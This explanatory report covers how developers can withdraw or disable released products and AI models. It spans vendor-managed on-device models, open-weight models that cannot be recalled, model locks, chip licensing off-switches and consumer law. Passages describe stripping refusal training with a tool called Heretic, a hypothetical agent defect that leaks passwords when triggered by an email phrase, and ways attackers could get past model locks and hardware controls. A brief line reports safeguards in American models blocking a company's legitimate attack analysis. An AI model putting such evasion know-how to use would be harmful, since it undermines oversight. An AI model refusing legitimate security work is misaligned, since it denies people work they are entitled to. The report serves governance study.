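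The last safeguard is a tested way to restore what was switched off. Mozilla had a replacement certificate but no tested way to get it to users quickly. It sent the fix through Studies, a system for testing changes to Firefox, and some people had to turn on usage data reporting to receive it. Mozilla later said it would delete the data, and it published separate fixes for older versions of the browser. Setting a test computer's clock forward a few weeks would probably have revealed the problem before any user noticed it.

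Google (2025) had to tell Chromecast owners not to factory reset their faulty devices, though a reset is an obvious thing to try. Devices had to stay online to receive the repair, according to CyberInsider's *Google rolls out fix for bricked Chromecast devices, but there's a catch* (2025), and owners who had already reset theirs could not set them up again until Google also updated its Home app on 20 March. A company that tests recovery only on devices that are working normally will miss problems like this.

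Letting owners restore the old firmware takes storage, engineers' time and regular testing. It can also weaken the switch, because owners can undo a justified shutdown as easily as a mistaken one. The heater company could require its own signature before a heater returns to the old version, but then owners could not restore their heaters without the company, and a thief with the signing key could reinstall the dangerous version.

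## What can a developer withdraw once a model runs on other people's machines?

A developer can withdraw a locally run model if its own software still manages the copy, as Google's Chrome browser does with its built-in model. If the developer has published the weights, it can stop offering the download, but it can't switch off the copies people already have.

A model on the developer's own servers is much easier to withdraw. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a US government order to suspend foreign nationals' access to two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't guarantee that it would exclude only foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for everyone, which needed no cooperation from users. By 9:59 p.m. requests to them returned an error, according to AI Central's *Grounded*.

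### Models that a vendor manages

In January 2025 Apple withdrew AI summaries of news notifications from people's phones. Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that run partly on the device, can condense several notifications from an app into one sentence. BBC News had complained that some summaries of its notifications were false. Apple first promised to make it clearer which notifications were summaries, then used iOS 18.3 to turn summaries off for news apps while leaving them on for other kinds of app, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025).

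This was a mild forced degradation. Apple controls the program that decides when to use the model, so it could stop the news summaries without deleting the model itself. Users could still get summaries of their group chats. But the change came in an operating-system update, iOS 18.3, so an iPhone presumably went on summarising the news until its owner installed it.

Google can change Gemini Nano, a small language model that Chrome has offered since 2024 and that runs on the user's computer. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) describes how the browser installs and updates the model. When a website or other application first uses a function that needs the model, Chrome tests the computer's graphics processor and downloads a larger or smaller version to suit it. Chrome checks for a new version every time it starts. Each update replaces all the weights, and Chrome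 switches to the new ones without restarting.

Chrome can also delete the model, even while someone is using it. It does this when the disk is nearly full, when an organisation's administrator has disabled the feature, or when a user has not met Google's eligibility criteria for 30 days. Chrome doesn't download the model again until an application requests it.

None of these reasons is a defect in the model. However, Google already has most of what it needs to withdraw a dangerous version. It could send a corrected one as an ordinary update, which would replace the old weights on computers that started Chrome with an internet connection and still met the model's requirements.

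Owners can now remove the model too. Android Authority reported that some users were annoyed in spring 2026 to find that Chrome had downloaded a multi-gigabyte file called weights.bin. Google told 9to5Google (2026) that in February it began rolling out a setting that turns off and removes the model, after which Chrome no longer downloads or updates it. Some of Chrome's AI features don't use the model and may keep running after it is removed, according to Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*.

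The setting helps an owner remove the model, but not keep an old version. To do that, she could perhaps copy weights.bin to another disk before the next update. Chrome should not affect that copy, but she would need another program to run it. If she found one, she could use the old version without Google managing it.

### Why deleting the download page leaves copies working

People who download an open-weight model are in that position from the start. The developer usually uploads the weights to a public site such as Hugging Face, the main library of open models. A user downloads them to her own disk, and the program that runs the model reads them from there, so her copy still works if the developer deletes the download page.

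Google could remove an app from its store and then delete it from people's phones, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot remotely delete copies that people have downloaded. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button".

Users have also altered many of the copies. Some fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, and publish the result under a new name. Others undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. The Financial Times did this to Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, using a free tool called Heretic, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Heretic's creator said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times.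 Those are his own figures, and one person may account for many downloads. Still, a developer that wanted to recall one model might have to find hundreds of altered versions, each with different weights and often a different name.

### Attempts to withdraw published models

Three Microsoft models have disappeared from their official pages since 2024, and each time somebody else kept a copy available.

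The first was WizardLM-2, a family of language models that Microsoft's WizardLM team released in April 2024. The team announced three sizes and claimed that the largest was highly competitive with the best proprietary models. Microsoft deleted the models a few hours later because the team had accidentally skipped toxicity testing, a required check for offensive or harmful output. By then, several people had downloaded the weights and uploaded them again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The quick deletion probably limited the number of early copies, but anyone who had a copy could still share it.

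OctoAI, a company that ran open models for its customers, had also put WizardLM-2 on its servers, and it later published its own toxicity test results. It offered the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", because Microsoft's team had made the largest WizardLM-2 by fine-tuning Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x22B. Someone searching OctoAI's list for "WizardLM" might have missed it.

The second was VibeVoice-TTS, which can turn a script into 90 minutes of speech with up to four speakers. Microsoft released it on 25 August 2025. On 4 September a group of volunteers, vibevoice-community (2025), made a backup because Microsoft had taken down the code and models. Microsoft restored the page the next day without the speech code. It explained in *VibeVoice* (2025) that it had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent".

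Weights are useless without a program to run them, so removing the code might have worked if the volunteers hadn't kept a copy, along with links to the weights. The volunteers could lawfully share the code because Microsoft had released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it. They later added a way to train the model on a new voice. Microsoft didn't say what the misuse was, but if it involved imitating real voices, the volunteers' version may be better suited to it than the original.

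In December 2025 Microsoft released a smaller, real-time speech model without the ability to clone voices. Adding an omitted ability is harder than copying a page before the developer deletes it, although someone might manage to retrain the missing part.

The latest case is Mage-Flow, an image generation and editing model that Microsoft released in July 2026, also under the MIT licence, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026). The model is no longer on its official Hugging Face page, but someone unaffiliated with Microsoft had archived the weights and uploaded them unaltered to the same site. The uploader writes on the copy's page, *Mage-Flow*, that the purpose is to keep the weights available for research.

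Copies may survive less reliably than these cases suggest. If a developer deletes a model and nobody uploads it again, few people will notice, so some successful withdrawals may have gone unreported. But people are more likely to keep copies of a capable model, and a dangerous model is likely to be capable.

Google made a more limited withdrawal in 2025. Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, had invented criminal allegations against her. On 31 October Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying models in a browser, VentureBeat reported. According to WTMA, Google said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there and that it had never intended the model for consumers. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API, which connects it to other software.

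Removing Gemma from AI Studio probably kept casual users from relying on it for facts, which was Google's stated aim, but it didn't affect the copies people had downloaded. In 2026, the Financial Times tested an altered version of Gemma 3, which answered a question about how to disperse chlorine gas in a crowded indoor space. In *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), Senator Marsha Blackburn's office accused the company of failing to respond meaningfully to her concerns.

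### A right to restrict "remotely or otherwise"

Some developers have claimed in their licences the power to intervene after release. CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), a licence for image generators such as Stable Diffusion, allows the licensor to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that breaks its terms (clause 7). The same clause lets the licensor update the model electronically and requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version.

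The licensor has the right but no means of using it, because a file of weights cannot receive instructions. BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, which explains a related licence for models that write code, acknowledges that the models have no built-in mechanism for restricting them. Someone who hosts the model on a server can revoke a user's access key, but this is true of any hosted model. A developer could distribute the weights with a program that checks for restrictions, but the user could run the weights in a different program.

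Even with a working mechanism, the clause would do little about a dangerous defect. The right to restrict covers only use that violates the licence, such as harassing people or giving medical advice, so it doesn't apply to someone who follows the rules with a defective model. The duty to use the latest version would be more useful, because a user who complied with it would install the correction herself.

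The RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licences, explains that the drafters meant this duty for critical failures. But the duty could also mean that users had to pay to install every new version, even a worse one, and people in the AI community objected. Some later licences dropped the duty, although users could have carried it out themselves. One of them, a BigCode licence reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, still reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", a power the licensor can't exercise.

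A licence may still deter misuse when the developer can't disable the model remotely. RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* argues that the restrictions do this because the licensor might enforce them. The licensor can ask a site to take down a derived model published without the required restrictions, or it can go to court. Enforcement is likely to work best against companies that publish under their own names. It won't do much about private misuse, because the licensor probably won't find out. Özcan and colleagues also doubt that developers can enforce such terms. They point to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

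### A dangerous defect in a local agent

The difference between managed and open copies would matter most if someone discovered a serious defect after a model had spread widely. Suppose a developer releases an agent, a model combined with a program that lets it do things on the user's computer, such as read email and pay bills. A year later, a researcher finds that a certain phrase in an incoming email makes the agent send its owner's passwords to a stranger.

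Suppose one million copies of a model are in use. Some came with a vendor's product, which can update them, so the reach model works for them as it does for a phone. Nobody can send a command to the open copies. The share of those that stops running is the share of users who hear a warning multiplied by the share of those users who act on it. All the numbers in this example are invented, and the developer wouldn't know most of them.

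| Copies | In use | How the developer reaches them | Stop | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-managed | 400,000 | Update: 95% connect, 98% of those install | 372,400 | 27,600 |
| Open, unaltered | 300,000 | Warning: 50% hear it, half of those act | 75,000 | 225,000 |
| Fine-tuned descendants | 250,000 | Warning: 20% hear it, half of those act | 25,000 | 225,000 |
| Open, on offline machines | 50,000 | Warning: 10% hear it, half of those act | 2,500 | 47,500 |

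About 525,000 copies are still running. The vendor-managed copies were 40 per cent of the total but are about 5 per cent of those still running.

Many people who use descendants of the model don't know which model theirs came from, so the warning reaches fewer of them. Some descendants may not have the defect, since further training can change how a model responds to a phrase, and a user can't be sure whether her version has it without testing it.

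Offline copies are the hardest to reach but matter least here, because an agent without a connection can't receive the email or send the passwords. But a defect that made the agent delete files on a certain date would affect offline copies too.

I assumed that half the users who hear the warning act on it.

That may be too low for a defect that exposes people's own passwords, and it would be far too high for some other dangers. If the agent were unusually good at breaking into other people's computers, users who wanted it for that would keep it, and the warning might alert more of them to it. Even if those users held only 1 per cent of the unaltered open copies, no warning could stop those 3,000 copies.

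The developer also has to decide how much to disclose. Users need the exact phrase to test their own versions, but attackers could use it against the roughly 478,000 online copies still running. Keeping the phrase secret until the vendor-managed copies had updated would protect their users, but users of open copies would have no fixed date by which they were safe.

### What can still be done about the copies

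The quickest measure is to get hosting sites to delist the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that a developer can't roll back an open-weight release, but that halting downloads can slow its spread. If delisting left the defective agent available only from obscure sites, and downloads fell from 5,000 a day to 500, it would prevent 135,000 downloads over thirty days. The warning stopped only 75,000 of the unaltered open copies, so delisting might do more good even though it doesn't stop any existing copies.

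A site also has to recognise copies that people upload again. Comparing hashes will find exact copies, but not models derived from the original. The Institute describes techniques for tracing which model another was derived from and for hiding a watermark in a model's weights. People can get round these techniques with some effort. The Institute thinks the main barrier to their adoption is building them into the sites that distribute models.

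The largest open models need more memory than an ordinary computer has, so many people use them on a hosting company's hardware. If the hosting company agrees, it can delist a model and also switch off the copies it runs, as easily as Anthropic switched off its own.

The Institute also suggests releasing a safer version of a harmful model so that the old one becomes obsolete sooner. Users who are worried about the defect should switch readily, especially if the new version is better in other ways. Models fine-tuned from the old version take longer to replace, because their makers have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected weights. Users who want what the developer removed have no reason to switch.

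Companies that run the websites and accounts an agent needs can protect people who have never heard of the defect. In the invented case, email providers could block messages containing the phrase, without anyone having to find or change the copies. If the providers that did so served 80 per cent of the online copies still running, and their filters caught 90 per cent of the messages, 72 per cent of the attacks would fail. Banks could likewise ask a person to confirm any payment that an agent starts.

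Refusing service to the agent itself is harder. A website may not be able to distinguish an agent from its owner if the agent uses her browser and password. The site could require agents to report their model and version, but someone who has altered a copy can make it report anything. A site that blocks every agent it detects will also block safe ones. Refusing service also doesn't help if the danger is something the model can do without any outside service, such as explaining how to make a poison.

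Developers have more options before they publish a model's weights. The Institute recommends releasing a model in stages and watching how people use it at each stage. A developer could offer the agent only on its own servers for six months, where the developer can still switch it off, and then publish the weights. This would reveal problems that appear in those six months, but not a defect that takes a year to find.

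### Which models this concerns

Many of the leading open-weight models in 2026 come from China. Chinese models account for 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, according to Stan (2026) in *Hugging Face CEO*. Moonshot, the Chinese maker of Kimi K3, says the model still trails the best from Anthropic and OpenAI but outperforms some closed models on certain tasks, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, has an MIT licence. Gemma, Llama and the withdrawn models above come from the American companies Google, Meta and Microsoft, respectively.

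Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase have confirmed that they run Chinese open-weight models, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. These models cost 60 to 90 per cent less than American alternatives. If one of them had a dangerous defect, American users would probably have to rely on a Chinese developer for an official fix, though anyone with the skill could attempt an unofficial one.

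A Chinese developer can't switch off a copy of its model that an American company runs on its own hardware, even if the Chinese government tells it to. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading American models. Their safeguards blocked the work, so it used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, on its own hardware.

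## Can AI models and chips be built to stop without renewed permission?

Engineers can probably build models and chips that stop without renewed permission, but this would have little effect on the models people have already downloaded or the chips they already own. A developer can lock a model before releasing it so it runs only on approved devices. A chip maker can design chips that stop or slow down unless somebody keeps renewing an operating licence, a signed permission that expires. Researchers have tested locks on fairly small models, but the chip schemes are still designs.

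Both approaches work by withholding permission, because the owner of an offline machine can block a stop signal.

### Weights that only one device can decrypt

A developer could encrypt a model's weights so that they can't be read without a key, and send the key only to approved users. But a computer has to decrypt the weights before it can use them, and a user who controls the memory that holds the decrypted weights can copy them.

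A secure processor area, also called a trusted execution environment, is meant to prevent this by keeping its code and data out of reach of the machine's owner and the rest of the computer, including the operating system. Many phones and PCs have one, and so does the H100, an Nvidia chip for AI data centres. The area also holds its own private key, which lets a remote server check what kind of device it is connected to.

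Vinjam and Narukulla (2025), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, describe how a developer could use this to tie a model to a device:

1. The device's secure area produces a signed report about its hardware.
2. The developer's licensing server checks the report against certificates from the secure area's manufacturer.
3. The server encrypts the key to the weights so that only this secure area can read it, and sends it to the device as part of a licence.
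4. The secure area recovers the key, and the device loads the decrypted weights into memory without saving them to disk.

An owner who copies the encrypted file to a second laptop can't decrypt it there, because that laptop's secure area has a different private key. Copying the licence doesn't help either. The scheme is a proposal by two independent researchers, and Vinjam has applied for patents on several parts of the larger system that includes it.

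This licence restricts which device can run the model, but not for how long. A developer could make the licence expire after, say, thirty days. The secure area would then erase the key, and the model couldn't run again until a new licence arrived. The device would need a clock or counter that its owner couldn't set back.

Fitting a large model into secure memory is a harder problem. A secure area typically has about 10 MB of memory, according to *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). Vinjam and Narukulla put a model with 70 billion weights at 38 GB, about 3,800 times that amount, even after compression to four bits per weight. A device with so little secure memory would have to keep most of the decrypted weights in ordinary memory, where a skilled owner might read them.

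The H100 has an advantage here because its secure area is on the AI chip itself. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), relying on a 2025 report, states that this kind of protection did not yet work across several AI chips at once, though Nvidia had suggested it would add that capability.

Secure areas also have flaws. Ansari lists repeated vulnerabilities in SGX, Intel's version of a secure area, including ones that let attackers infer secrets from side effects of a calculation. Engineers have mostly designed chip security to protect users from outsiders, but a model lock has to protect the developer's secrets from the user, who has the device at home and can spend as long as she likes attacking it.

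Some designs don't address how to protect the key. *LoREnc* (2026) encrypts only part of a model that runs on a user's device, and tests whether someone without the key can reconstruct that part. It assumes that the keys are safe in a secure area and does not consider leaked keys. Good results would therefore show that the missing weights are hard to guess, but not that the device's owner can't get the key.

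### Weights with a part missing

Another way to lock a model is to remove a small part of it and treat that part as the key. Wang and colleagues' system, ADALOC, does this. A neural network is made of layers of neurons, small units that multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results. ADALOC scores each neuron by adding up its weights, ignoring minus signs. For example, a neuron with the weights 3, −4 and 1 scores 8.

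ADALOC uses the top-scoring 5 per cent of neurons in each layer as the key. It records the positions and values of their weights, then replaces those values with zeros. Anyone can see where the zeros are, so only the original values need to stay secret. Writing those values back restores the model.

Removing the key has a large effect because big weights tend to influence the output most. One image classifier's accuracy fell from 81.4 to 1.2 per cent on a test with 100 categories. The accuracy of a language model that sorted news articles into four categories fell from 87.2 to 25.3 per cent. Both locked models did about as well as guessing.

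Earlier locks could also stop a model from working without its key, but they tended to fail when somebody trained the locked model further for a new task. The training changed the weights outside the key, and the model began to work without it. ADALOC freezes those weights, so later training changes only the key.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on ResNet-152, an image classifier. They locked it for recognising handwritten digits and then adapted it to other tasks. One was CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, on which guessing gives 1 per cent:

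| Method | Accuracy with the key | Accuracy without the key |
|---|---|---|
| ADALOC | 88.88% | 1.02% |
| CoreLocker | 87.35% | 76.26% |
| NNSplitter | 87.35% | 86.20% |
| AdvParams | 87.35% | 87.01% |

AdvParams's poor result of 87.01 per cent measures how well its lock survives an update. On the original digits, all four methods kept accuracy without the key to between 10 and 11 per cent, roughly the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. By this measure, a developer that never updated its model would gain little from ADALOC.

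Wang and colleagues also tested the lock against an attacker who retrained the model on a fifth of the training data for the new task. On CIFAR-100 the attacker reached 6.1 per cent accuracy. On two easier sets of images with ten categories each, the attacker's best results were 28.3 and 26.6 per cent, against more than 91 per cent for authorised users. Those two results are well above chance but probably too low to be useful.

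The lock can reduce accuracy for legitimate users. On a test of classifying the sentiment of tweets, the language model DeBERTa scored 66.20 per cent with ADALOC and 74.50 per cent with ordinary training. Wang and colleagues describe ADALOC's performance as fully comparable to ordinary training, which is true of most of their image tests but not of this one.

The mathematical argument for the lock is also weaker than the experiments. It sets a limit on how much the output of a simple kind of network can vary, and locking multiplies the main part of this limit by at most 0.95^L, where L is the number of layers. With 152 layers the factor is about 0.0004, but with 12 it is 0.54. A model whose output varies about half as much might still rank the right answer first, so for shallower networks the evidence that the lock works comes from the experiments.

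Those tests covered several families of image classifier and three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa). All of them choose from a fixed list of categories, while a chatbot writes text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a generative model's abilities may be spread more widely among its weights, which could make the key less stable. They leave such models to future work.

### Why a lock can't recall a model

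A lock controls who can start using a model, but to recall the model, the developer has to stop someone who already has access. If the key or the decrypted weights have ever been in memory that a user can read, she can save them and keep using the model even if the developer's server stops authorizing it.

*CryptoTensors* (2025) describes an encrypted file format for language models. The user's computer gets the key from a remote server, which can apply the developer's licence terms. But the user needs only Python, a common programming language, to decrypt and run the model, so the decrypted weights presumably end up in ordinary memory, where the user could copy them. The server could later refuse to provide the key, but it couldn't delete a copy the user had already saved.

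An ADALOC user who has the unencrypted key and writes the missing values back has a complete model. Wang and colleagues suggest changing the key with every update, which protects new versions from people who have an old key but doesn't help if the old version is the dangerous one. They list key revocation as a subject for future research.

Once one person publishes a model's decrypted weights, even people who never had permission can run it. If 100,000 people have access to the model and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of publishing the weights (both numbers are invented), the chance that at least one of them does so is about 63 per cent.

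A lock could support a recall if the essential weights never left the secure area and the area erased them when permission ran out. Wang and colleagues describe a design that keeps the key weights in the secure area and does their part of the calculation there. But 5 per cent of the 38 GB model's weights would take up about 1.9 GB, which is 190 times the 10 MB a secure area typically has.

*LLA* (2025) puts the key in the AI chip instead. The locked model shuffles some of its intermediate results, and a chip with the right key puts them back in order. This should make it harder for the owner to copy a working model to another machine, but a chip that keeps its key can run the model indefinitely. To stop the model, the developer would also need a way to make the key expire.

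Developers have to apply any of these locks before release. If a developer locked its next model to run only on approved devices, that model would not be open-weight in the usual sense.

*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes a lock that works with openly released models. The method rebuilds parts of the model so that further training costs more, while anyone can still run it. That might discourage people from removing a model's safety training, but it can't stop the model, because nobody needs permission to run it.

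### A chip with thousands of switches

A switch in the chip doesn't depend on the model having a lock. The first section described Petrie's design as a single circuit with a usage allowance. The design would put thousands of these circuits, which he calls security blocks, in each AI chip. Each block sends out its own 128-bit random number and raises its allowance only when the authority that grants permission has signed a licence for that number. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the part of the chip it controls.

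That part does a small but necessary job, such as sending data left or right. If enough of these jobs stop, the chip produces wrong results. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them.

An old licence would work again only if a block repeated an old random number. Petrie puts the chance at about one in 10^25, assuming 36 trillion earlier licences. His stated inputs multiply to 3.65 trillion, but the chance is negligible either way.

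The arithmetic behind Petrie's estimate of the space required is correct. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Their share of the chip's surface could differ somewhat if their transistors were packed more or less densely than the rest. Petrie also expects the blocks to complicate the chip's layout.

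Having many blocks makes a chip harder to attack but also increases the risk that one will halt part of it by accident. Suppose each block has a hypothetical one-in-a-million chance per year of wrongly halting its part of the chip, and one such fault would spoil the chip's results. With 10,000 blocks per chip, about 1 per cent of chips would fail each year, or roughly 1,000 in a data centre with 100,000 chips. Petrie thinks the methods chip makers already use to prevent faults in other circuits would reduce this risk.

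The random numbers could also worry the owner. If 10,000 blocks each send 16 bytes, the chip sends out 160 kB every time it renews its licences. Petrie estimates about 10 kB, which would fit a chip with closer to 1,000 blocks. Some data centres have no outside connection because their operators fear leaks. These operators would have to let out random-looking data that they couldn't distinguish from encrypted secrets.

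Petrie's main aim is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, for example by a secret project with a billion dollars, so the scheme can still work if some attacks succeed. Somebody who spends months physically altering a chip gains the use of only that chip, whereas somebody who extracts the weights from a locked model can give them to everybody.

### Stolen and lost signing keys

The authority's private key is an exception, because one theft could affect every chip that accepts its signatures. The thief could sign unlimited licences to keep those chips running, without touching any of them. If the authority lost the key instead, the chips would stop because it could no longer renew their licences.

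In Petrie's main design the public key is part of the circuit, so an attacker can't replace it, but neither can the authority if the matching private key is stolen. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. If ten equal batches had separate keys, one stolen private key would let the thief authorize a tenth of the chips.

Backup copies of the keys protect against loss but create more opportunities for theft. Petrie also recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use the keys. As with the heater company's keys, this makes theft harder but renewal less reliable. If licences last only a few days, delays by a few of these parties could accidentally stop a data centre.

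### Chips that slow down

Offline licensing is a related proposal that can slow a chip instead of stopping it. The chip can check its licence without a connection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists three parts that it needs: a licence for a certain amount of work, a meter for that work, and a way to restrict the chip when the licence runs out.

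In one proposed version, each licence names one chip and carries a serial number. The chip rejects any licence with a lower number than the last one it used, so the owner can't go back to an old one. This requires secure memory that keeps the number when the power is off, but the chip should not have to send out random numbers before each renewal, which would suit a data centre without an outside connection. The authority could issue a year's licences in advance, but it could not then stop the chip during that year.

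The choice of meter affects who notices the restriction. Clock cycles, the regular steps in which a chip works, are fairly easy to count, but they add up whatever the chip is doing. Counting certain kinds of multiplication or the data moved between chips would track AI work more closely. O'Gara and colleagues suggest measuring several things at once, which would also make it harder to cheat by tampering with one meter.

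Ansari describes a version in which an expired chip falls back to 1 per cent of its normal performance. A training run that would have taken a month would then take more than eight years, making the chip nearly useless for training. However, it could still run a finished model. Vinjam and Narukulla estimate that an H100 can produce about 90 tokens (words or parts of words) per second with their 38 GB model. If the restriction slowed this in proportion, the chip would still produce almost one token per second, or a page of text in perhaps fifteen minutes. That would irritate users of a customer-service chatbot, but it would not greatly hinder someone who wants one set of dangerous instructions.

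Intel already sells licences, through Intel On Demand, that unlock functions built into its processors. This is some evidence that chip licensing is practical, but Intel's customers are ordinary companies that want support and a good relationship with their supplier. A government that wanted to stop a chip in hostile hands would need much stronger protection against tampering.

### A second processor to enforce rules

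Petrie and colleagues propose a more selective system called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to and from the AI chip would pass through this second processor, which could check them against a set of rules. For example, it could require a licence for a very large training run but allow ordinary work without one.

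If someone tried to open the enclosure, a detection system would erase the secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. This system protects the remote switch, and Petrie and colleagues keep it separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it from a distance.

The guarantee processor could also encrypt a model's weights so that only particular devices could decrypt them. Combined with an expiring licence, this might come close to an off switch for a single model. If a model had a dangerous defect, the authority could stop renewing permission for that model while the chips continued with other work. But this would work only if the weights had never left the protected devices, so it would not work for any model whose developer has published the weights.

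The same hardware could also prevent a developer from switching off its model. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a country could receive irrevocable private access to another country's model, without being able to copy or change it. This would assure the developer that its model couldn't spread, and the user that it would keep working. Because the hardware would support both revocable and irrevocable access, whoever writes the rules would have to choose between them.

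Petrie and colleagues admit that the enclosure and the methods of checking AI work could take several years to develop. Ansari argues that the enclosure doesn't have to be impossible to open, as long as inspectors can tell that someone has opened it, as in international nuclear inspections. This approach seems reasonable for a few hundred large data centres, but it would be less useful for laptops because nobody is going to inspect them all.

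### What a chip licence would miss

Chip licences would not affect existing chips unless their owners could be made to install them. Petrie's security blocks have to be built into the chip from the start. He has also proposed a firmware off-switch that would use security hardware chips already have, but chips already sold would need an update, which their owners might refuse.

Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop licensing hardware, which would then take another 4 years to spread widely enough. On that estimate, a programme that began at the end of 2026 would take five and a half to eight years, finishing between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

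*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that a significant share of the world's computing power would remain outside any such system during the transition. This share could fall quickly once new chips had the switch. Petrie cites research that found the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubling every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a switch, the old chips' share would fall to half after ten months and about 6 per cent after forty. But anyone who had 1,000 old chips could still run whatever they could run on them before.

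Disabling a whole chip is also a crude way to stop one bad model. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) objects that a complete shutdown would disrupt other work on the same system. If a hospital used the same chips to run a defective chatbot and to analyse scans, an expired licence would stop both.

Petrie mentions licences for particular weights as a possible extension. An altered copy of a model can get past a blocklist because its hash has changed, but it wouldn't run on a chip that ran only approved models. However, a researcher who fine-tuned a model ten times in an afternoon would need ten approvals, or a general permission that someone else could abuse.

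Most of these proposals also exclude the computers people use to run models at home. O'Gara and colleagues want to target the developers of the most advanced models, who may use more than 100,000 H100s. High-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced as of 2023. Such a narrow target makes licensing more practical and spares nearly everyone else, but it would also leave models running on ordinary laptops unaffected.

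Such a laptop can already run a fairly large model. Vinjam and Narukulla describe personal computers costing $3,000 to $5,000 that can hold their 38 GB model. One with Apple's M4 Max chip can read 400 GB from memory per second. It has to read all 38 GB for each token, so it can produce about ten tokens per second. Elsewhere they assume 32, which is higher than this calculation supports. An unrestricted laptop would therefore be about ten times as fast as an H100 that had fallen back to 1 per cent.

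Governments could in theory require licences for laptops and phones too, but then mistakes would harm ordinary people. If a billion devices had to renew every month and 99.99 per cent of renewals succeeded (invented figures), 100,000 devices would wrongly stop or slow down each month. Some owners would be unable to work or call a doctor, and most owners would never have run a dangerous model.

### The approaches compared

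Ansari classifies hardware off-switches and remote disablement as needing research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototypes. In the table, "in the clear" means in a form the user can read and copy.

| Approach | What it can stop | What it needs | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights, decrypted in ordinary memory | Use by people who have never had the key | A server that issues keys | A published file format that works with common AI software |
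| Encrypted weights in a secure processor area | One model on one device, if the licence expires and the weights are never in the clear | A secure area large enough for the model; a trusted clock or counter | Secure areas are on sale; tying a model's licence to one is a proposal |
| Keyed weights (ADALOC) | Use by people who have never had the key in the clear | Secure storage for the missing weights | Tested on image and text classifiers, not on chatbots |
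| Offline licensing | All work on a chip, or most of its speed | A meter, secure memory and regular licences | A design for AI chips; Intel sells licences for processor functions |
| Embedded security blocks | All work on a chip | New chips and regular licences | A design without a prototype |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Selected kinds of work, perhaps a single model | A guarantee processor, a tamper-proof enclosure and agreed rules | A design that could take several years to develop |

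## Who may lawfully disable a product or model that someone else holds?

A company can usually disable a product it has sold if the customer knowingly agreed, a safety regulator requires it or a court orders it. A seller that disables a product on its own authority to win a dispute with a customer takes a serious legal risk. The main AI laws and bills on shutdowns direct their orders at developers and other companies, and none creates a way to switch off a model that someone has already downloaded.

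### Changes that a contract allows

Vendors that disable products usually cite a contract. Amazon and its customers disagreed about whether the Kindle terms allowed deletion, and licensors using the OpenRAIL-M licences claim a right to restrict a model remotely. But consumer law limits what a seller can achieve through its terms.

The EU's Digital Content Directive, adopted in 2019, has a rule for digital products that a trader supplies over a period of time, such as a subscription app. Under Article 19, the trader may make changes beyond those needed to keep the product working as promised only if:

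1. The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
2. The change costs the consumer nothing extra.
3. The trader tells the consumer about it clearly.

If the change makes the product worse in more than a minor way, the trader must also give reasonable notice, and the consumer can end the contract free of charge within 30 days. The consumer does not have this right to end the contract if the trader lets them keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still works as promised.

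Suppose a customer pays €120 for a year of a photo-editing app, and after six months the company removes the tool she bought it for. If the contract allowed the change, she can cancel and get back about €60 for the remaining months, but she can't make the company restore the tool.

The Digital Content Directive doesn't apply to software built into a phone or thermostat. A separate directive on the sale of goods covers that software, and it has no equivalent rule about later changes. The Digital Content Directive also excludes most free, open-source software, which probably leaves out many open-weight models. It may cover a free product that collects personal data, but the right to end the contract is of little use when there is no money to refund.

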